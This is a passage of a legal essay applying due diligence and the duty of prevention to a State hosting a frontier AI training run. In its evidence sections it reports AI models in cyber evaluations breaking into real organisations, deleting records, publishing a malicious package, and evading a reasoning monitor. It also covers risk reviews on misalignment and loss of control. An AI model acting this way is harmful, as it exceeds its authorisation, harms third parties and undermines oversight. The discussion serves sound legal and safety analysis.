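Ridings's first report (A/CN.4/792, 4 March 2026) is introductory. *Due diligence in international law*, an official International Law Commission guide to the project, describes it as covering terminology, the commission's earlier work, material from the late nineteenth century onwards and questions for later study. According to the commission's daily bulletin, Ridings introduced the report on 29 June, and the commission debated it from 30 June until she summed up on 7 July.

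In her 2025 talk to the Council of Europe's legal advisers, Ridings explained how the confusion arose. Due diligence began in the nineteenth century as part of what a State owed others in return for sovereignty over its territory. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court appears to have treated it as a specific duty. By the early 2000s, scholars preferred to see it as a standard of conduct that applies to other duties. The older view that it is a duty in itself returned when governments explained how international law applies in cyberspace.

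The climate opinion partly supports each side. The Court called due diligence "a standard of conduct", which favours State B. But *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (Ridings, 2026) points out that the Court also placed the duty to prevent environmental harm within the broader "no harm" principle from *Corfu Channel*. The Court did not say whether that principle creates a similar duty for other kinds of harm, so Ridings treats the question as open.

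States are divided as well. Oyarzábal told the commission that several governments in the climate proceedings had argued for a due diligence duty that extends beyond environmental harm and has no threshold of significance, while the United States had opposed any such general duty. Sulyok takes the broader view, reading *Corfu Channel* as confirming that the principle behind prevention is not confined to environmental law.

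Oyarzábal proposed treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and the duty of prevention as its specific form in environmental law. The duty of prevention would have a threshold of significant harm and require impact assessment, and due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a State has complied with it.

This arrangement might give State A a general rule that covers AI but not the tools to enforce it. Impact assessment would belong to the environmental branch, and courts have developed precaution mainly in environmental cases. State A would therefore have to show that a diligent State takes precautions against every kind of harm. Oyarzábal was wary of that step and warned that moving rules from environmental law into general international law could distort them.

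Ridings's report may not resolve this problem soon. Ridings wrote that the climate opinions had clarified the factors for judging diligence, but Papadaki, who quotes the passage in *In a general manner*, thought it did not yet clearly identify them. Oyarzábal recalled that the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had discontinued its own study because it could not find a workable method for comparing different fields. He agreed with Ridings that it was too early to decide whether due diligence is a primary obligation, which tells States how to behave, or part of the law on responsibility for breaches.

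Coco and Dias think the label matters less than what States must do. They describe a "patchwork" of duties that require diligence, and suggest that compliance may involve impact assessments, testing, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation. For dangerous applications, such as AI that controls power systems in nuclear facilities, they say even the slightest chance of a malfunction calls for "the utmost care".

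Coco and Dias's approach would suit a government that wants to behave responsibly better than it would suit State A, which has to identify the obligation State B breached before it can take countermeasures. They were also writing mainly about narrow systems that fail in unfamiliar situations, and did not have to explain how the law treats a general system that might escape human control. For now, State A should plead a free-standing duty of diligence only as an alternative to the duty of prevention.

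### The comparison with solar geoengineering

Finding a duty that covers the danger does not settle how far that duty restricts a technology. Sulyok's article is about solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight away from it, for example by having aircraft constantly spray fine particles into the stratosphere.

Solar geoengineering resembles advanced AI quite closely. Supporters hope it will prevent a disaster, one State could use it without asking the others, and the effects could reach everybody. It might disrupt the monsoon, and a sudden halt after years of spraying would make temperatures jump. The United Nations Environment Programme considers current knowledge "extremely limited".

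Sulyok describes three readings of the duty of prevention:

- **Prohibition.** A State may not deploy the technology as long as nobody can exclude cross-border harm with certainty.
- **Safeguards.** A State may go ahead if it meets certain conditions. The International Law Commission's 2021 guidelines on the atmosphere, for instance, call for "prudence and caution", openness and impact assessments.
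- **Side effects.** A State may go ahead as long as it takes some steps to limit the damage and deals with whatever harm follows.

The prohibition reading would stop State B's training run, because nobody can prove that the model is safe. The side-effects reading would require little more than an assessment and a promise to make amends, and that promise would be useless after human extinction.

Sulyok rejects the side-effects reading because it removes most of what makes the duty preventive. She finds strong arguments for treating deployment as unlawful, and cites the Court's remark in *Bosnian Genocide* that a State cannot satisfy a duty to prevent something if it actively takes part in it. That argument is weaker against State B if a private company is training the model and the government only allows it.

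The prohibition reading also goes further than most authorities. Due diligence does not require a State to guarantee that no harm will occur, and *Pulp Mills* left the burden of proof on the complaining State. Sulyok points to the banned practices in the EU's AI Act as a precedent for prohibition, but EU legislation does not show that custom requires a ban. She also mentions that in 1996 the Court did not find nuclear weapons unlawful on account of their capacity to harm people and the environment, an argument State B would certainly use.

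The safeguards reading therefore seems the most defensible. It would let State B continue, but only if it carried out a proper assessment, was open enough for other governments to judge the danger, and acted with caution. But Sulyok notes that words such as "prudence" are difficult to turn into precise requirements for a particular project.

State A should not expect the law to be stricter on AI than on geoengineering. Spraying particles into the stratosphere is plainly physical, and its effects are environmental. Scientists can model some of the harm, and Sulyok reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has high confidence in its findings on what would happen if spraying stopped. With AI, State A would have to argue each of these points before a court could choose between prohibition and safeguards.

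Sulyok notes that it is unclear whether research requires as much care as deployment. State B would probably describe its training run as research. The distinction often makes sense for geoengineering, because a small experiment releases few particles, but it makes less sense for an AI model that could escape or be stolen before anyone decides to deploy it.

Sulyok's discussion of treaties helps State A more. Suppose State B and the other leading AI powers agreed by treaty to permit frontier training runs under very light conditions. She argues that a treaty cannot make other States bear serious harm without their consent. The AI powers might instead try to change custom, but that would require the practice of the States most affected. Drawing on Judge Weeramantry's view in the nuclear weapons case, she argues that these include the States that would suffer the harm, not just those that possess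 the technology. On that reasoning, State A would keep any claim it has under custom, even if every State with a frontier developer signed the treaty.

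## A State hosting a frontier training run: how much evidence is enough

Suppose that the duty of prevention covers the harm State A fears, so that State A and State B disagree only about evidence and care. In December 2026, a company in State B is about to train a model more capable than any that exists. State B's government has published a short policy paper on AI safety, but it has no law on frontier models and has not studied this training run. State A says that State B is ignoring a risk of catastrophe, and State B answers that nobody has shown it a risk.

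### What AI models have already done

State A would probably begin with a series of break-ins by AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) was the first public account of three of them, in which models made by Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, got into the real systems of three outside organisations during tests. Nine days before that account was published, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

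In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much fuller analysis. The models had been doing hacking exercises against fictional targets and had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise because its name resembled the fictional target's, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

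Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational mistakes. It later concluded that the models also tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and were willing to do harm to finish a task. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from different points in the transcript with the evidence edited. Clearer signs that the internet was real did little to change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

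Other findings help State B. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that come with released versions, and in some cases they tried to stop.

State A should have little trouble proving the break-ins. Courts tend to give weight to statements against interest, and a company seldom gains by announcing that its product attacked third parties. State B might answer that Anthropic openly supports slowing frontier development by agreement, and so has some interest in making the technology look dangerous. That is a fair objection to Anthropic's interpretation of the break-ins, but the company says it notified everyone affected, and those organisations could confirm what happened to them.

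### From a break-in to a catastrophe

No one died in these incidents. State A has to make several further claims to argue from them to a risk of mass death or a lasting loss of control, and the evidence is stronger for some of those claims than for others.

- **The new model will be more capable.** State B can hardly dispute this, since it is the reason for training the model.
- **It will still behave badly.** In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models. The trend is encouraging, but Anthropic could not find a single cause for the behaviour, and its checks before release had not revealed how serious it was.
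- **People will not notice or stop it in time.** Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning misled it.
- **It could do enough damage.** This claim has the least evidence behind it, because nobody has seen an AI system cause mass death or escape human control for good.

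State B would rely on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. But it used evidence published before December 2025, and the incidents all happened later. It also noted that models were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and that it had become more common for models to tell a test from real use. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

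The experts acknowledged that evidence about future capabilities relies on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. They also disagreed about how likely loss of control is, and the legal blog Inside Privacy highlighted their warning that views vary widely.

State B could also make a more sceptical argument. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. If this view is right, a sudden jump from better models to an uncontrollable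 one is less likely than many forecasts assume.

This argument applies better to hospitals and law firms adopting AI than to cyberattacks, because an organisation has to reorganise itself to benefit from AI but not to be attacked by it. Some catastrophes would still face practical obstacles, since someone who wants to release a pathogen needs a laboratory as well as instructions. State B also cannot cite Kapoor and colleagues as a reason to do nothing. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, want regular tests to give early warning of it, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

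### What a "low" risk proves

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the company's claims about catastrophic risk, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has examined. The report also lists the limitations of those claims, including that a model's relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". State A would certainly quote that limitation, because State B's company is about to increase the scale.

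In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions where the stakes are high. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

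State B would quote the conclusion, and State A would quote the reason for it. The reason matters more here because a frontier training run is an attempt to remove the limit the reviewers relied on. A rating for July's models is therefore weak evidence about a model that does not exist yet.

The review has weaknesses as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and gave the company the right to veto publication. Their criticism is probably more credible because Anthropic could have blocked it but let it through without redactions.

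Anthropic has also raised its rating for this danger from "very low" in its previous report to "low", which is unfavourable to State B, as the security blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the separate danger that AI takes over research, including research on AI. METR again agreed that the risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a government will have less time to reconsider an old assessment.

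### Is that enough?

A purely theoretical danger would presumably not be enough, but State A can point to observed behaviour, a mechanism by which the same behaviour in a stronger model could do much greater harm, and evaluators who have studied these particular systems. A company that rates a risk as low after a long assessment is also treating the risk as something that can be investigated, which is hard to reconcile with calling it purely theoretical.

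The answer may depend on how a court describes the danger. The evidence is easily sufficient if the danger is that a frontier model could do significant harm abroad through computer networks. But if the danger is that this training run could end in human extinction, State B can fairly say that every indication so far concerns something much smaller. State A would have to persuade the court that early signs of such a catastrophe would look like these smaller failures. That argument is reasonable, but it is an inference, and no court has applied the test to a disputed danger of this kind.

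State A would probably succeed in showing at least that State B must investigate. The Institute of International Law's 2025 resolution sets a lower threshold for requiring an assessment than for requiring precautionary measures, and the break-ins meet the lower one even if State A makes no argument about extinction. Whether State B must also restrict the company is a closer question. The better view is that it must take moderate precautions now, and that how much more it must do depends on what it finds.

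### Multiplying by a number nobody has

The Court has said that risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Everyone agrees that an AI catastrophe would be severe, so the argument is about probability.

State A could offer expert estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects several. Bengio spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, assuming someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task.

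These are personal judgements about AI in general, but State A is complaining about a single training run in one country. If a 10% chance of catastrophe were spread evenly over a hundred frontier runs, each run would carry a risk of about 0.1%. In reality the risk would not be evenly spread, and nobody knows which run would carry most of it.

The next table uses invented figures and rests on three assumptions: a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a security programme costing $100 million would remove a tenth of the risk, and halting the run would remove all of the risk but cost $1 trillion in lost benefits.

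| Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Security programme: cost per expected death avoided | Halt: cost per expected death avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | $12,500 | $12.5 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million | $125 | $125,000 |
| 10% | 800 million | $1.25 | $1,250 |

Expected deaths in the bottom row are ten thousand times those in the top row, and the precautionary principle does not establish which row a judge should use. Principle 15 bars a government from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, but it does not quantify that uncertainty.

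For the security programme, the choice of probability hardly matters, because even $12,500 per life is cheap by the standards of almost any safety regulator. State A can therefore argue for measures like this without proving any of the probabilities. A halt would be cheap at a probability of 10%, but at 0.001% it would cost about as much per life as US regulators are usually prepared to spend, so a court that ordered one would in effect have to choose a probability.

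The method also gives no reason to choose a probability of 0.001% over one in a billion. At one in a billion, expected deaths would fall to eight, and even the security programme would cost $125 million for each death avoided. Conversely, someone who is allowed to imagine any disaster can always make the number of victims large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. A court needs some way to decide which dangers to count before it multiplies probabilities by deaths, and a threshold of evidence provides one.

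The table also assumes that stopping State B's company removes the danger, which would be wrong if a less careful State C trained a similar model soon afterwards. Multiplying probability by deaths equates a 1 in 100,000 chance that everybody dies with the certain death of 80,000 people. A government might reasonably do more to avoid extinction because it is permanent, but the law does not specify how much more.

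### What State B would have to do

The 2026 evidence gives some idea of what due diligence would require of State B.

State B's government would first have to assess the planned run. Because the reassuring findings about July's models depended on what those models could not do, it would have to repeat the assessment as the new model improved. It should not simply accept the developer's conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research, it agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

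State B could not easily argue that outside assessment is impractical. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* of the dangers from AI agents inside their own companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and mentioned a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. This voluntary conduct is good evidence of what is feasible, though it does not create customary law.

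State B could fairly point out that assessment has limits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) described the science of loss of control as "nascent", with no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She also thought it hard to tell whether training had made models safer or had only taught them to do well on safety tests. State B therefore cannot owe State A a reliable measurement of the danger, but it can owe a serious attempt with the best methods available and an honest account of what those methods miss.

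State B would also need rules that bind the company. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A legal requirement to isolate dangerous tests, and to check the isolation, would cost little compared with a training run. State B could also require the company to protect the model from theft and keep the ability to shut it down, and it could have inspectors verify compliance.

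Monitoring and incident reporting depend on each other. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which its models had internet access. That set contained the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 but was not found until August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery does nothing about an incident nobody has looked for, so a careful State would require companies to search for incidents as well as report them.

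Finally, State B would have to talk to State A. It could notify State A of the planned run, answer questions and warn it quickly if a model reached systems on State A's territory. State B would not have to hand over the company's secrets. The two governments could instead agree on an evaluator that sees everything and reports its conclusions to both. The Court treats co-operation as a customary duty in environmental matters, so a refusal to discuss the run would be among the easier failures to prove.

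### Three American laws as a yardstick

The United States has no federal statute that covers all of this, but three states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on frontier AI. *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, describes the first two, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the third.

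| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Broadly similar to the other two, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

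New York's deadline is clearly the stricter of the two. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly outside audit, which is the closest of these duties to the assessment State A wants. California's law defines catastrophic risk to include a model that evades its developer's control and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Its legislature thus treated loss of control as a danger concrete enough to regulate, and covered the development of models as well as their release.

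These laws do not show that custom requires the same of State B, because American states passed them to protect their own public and the reports go to American authorities, not to foreign governments. But due diligence depends on what can reasonably be expected of a State, and State B would find it hard to call incident reports or audits unreasonable when the home states of leading AI companies require them. Without a comparable law, State B looks careless. If it adopted and enforced all three sets of duties, State A's case would become much weaker, although State A could still argue that a particular run required more.

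State B should not treat the three laws as a complete defence either. They rely mainly on disclosure, reporting and audit, and a company could publish a poor safety framework and follow it. If an audit revealed a serious danger, a diligent government would have to act.

### Why care is not a ban

Due diligence requires State B to take reasonable measures, and it can do so while the training run continues, even if State A wants the run stopped. Likewise, State B need not close the paper mill on the border river merely because the new bleach might be harmful.

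People who think that nobody can make such a run safe are asking for new law. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a treaty that would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. Treaties sometimes restate existing duties, so the proposal does not prove that customary law lacks a ban. But a judge could not derive the figure of 10²⁴ from a duty to take "all appropriate measures", and Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

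Their strategic argument also makes a halt by one country harder to justify as a precaution. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Six months of safety research could be valuable, but State B could reasonably doubt that it would outweigh the disadvantages of a halt.

Care may still require a pause. If evaluators found that the company could not contain its model, or if the company refused them access, a pause might be the only appropriate measure left to State B. State B could also make each stage of training conditional on the results of the previous one. Such measures are plausible, since Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. A duty to pause until the company fixes an identified problem is much easier to defend than a duty to stop until somebody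 proves that AI is harmless.

### What precaution adds to a claim for countermeasures

Suppose State B does nothing, and State A considers withholding what it owes under the trade agreement as a countermeasure. State B can breach the duty of prevention by failing to take care, even if no harm has occurred. If State B owes the duty to all States, any of them may complain, but it is disputed whether a State that is not itself injured may take countermeasures.

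Precaution helps State A with one part of its claim, the argument that State B should have responded to plausible indications of danger but failed to. Without precaution, State B could reply that it had no reason to act until somebody had established the danger.

To establish a breach, State A still has to prove which reasonable measures State B failed to take. Even excellent evidence that the training run is dangerous would not show that State B was careless, because an activity can remain dangerous after a government has taken every reasonable measure.

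Precaution does not make a breach by State B any easier to prove. The "plausible indications" test applies to the danger, not to State B's conduct, so State A cannot treat plausible indications of a breach as if they established one. Nor can it argue that uncertainty about the breach is no reason to postpone countermeasures. Principle 15 concerns measures to prevent environmental damage and does not change the rules for responding to an unlawful act.

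This is a practical problem because much of the important evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A foreign government would know less than METR did. It might find no public sign of an assessment and conclude that State B never carried one out, when State B's security agency had spent months examining the model in private.

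In *Corfu Channel*, the Court said that a State which cannot get direct proof from another State's territory may rely more freely on inferences and circumstantial evidence. If State B refused every request for information, State A could ask a tribunal to draw conclusions from the refusal. State A would still have to offer facts that support those conclusions, and a government may have legitimate reasons for keeping details of a powerful model secret.

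State A would also bear the consequences of a mistake. The International Law Commission wrote in its commentary to Article 49 of its 2001 articles on State responsibility (a separate text from its articles on transboundary harm of the same year) that a State which takes countermeasures on its own assessment of the situation "does so at its own risk". Good faith does not excuse that State if its assessment proves wrong.

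State A could be wrong about the law, for instance if the duty of prevention did not cover the kind of harm it feared. It could be wrong about the danger, if a tribunal found the indications too speculative. Or it could be wrong about State B's conduct, as in the case of the secret assessment. Precaution reduces only the risk of being wrong about the danger, and State A still needs evidence that meets the threshold.

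Some strategists expect States to go much further than withholding trade benefits. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a State which loses control of its AI endangers all the others, so rivals may sabotage a threatening project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They are describing deterrence and do not claim that the law permits it. Under Article 50 of the same 2001 articles, countermeasures do not affect the ban on threatening or using force, so State A could not justify a strike on the data centre as a countermeasure, however dangerous the training run.

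State A can take the safer steps of sending State B the evidence, asking what assessment it has made and proposing an outside evaluator. State A would normally have to call on State B to comply and offer to negotiate before taking countermeasures anyway. If State B then produces a serious assessment, State A has avoided committing an unlawful act. If State B refuses to look at the evidence, State A can use the refusal to help prove that State B failed to take care.
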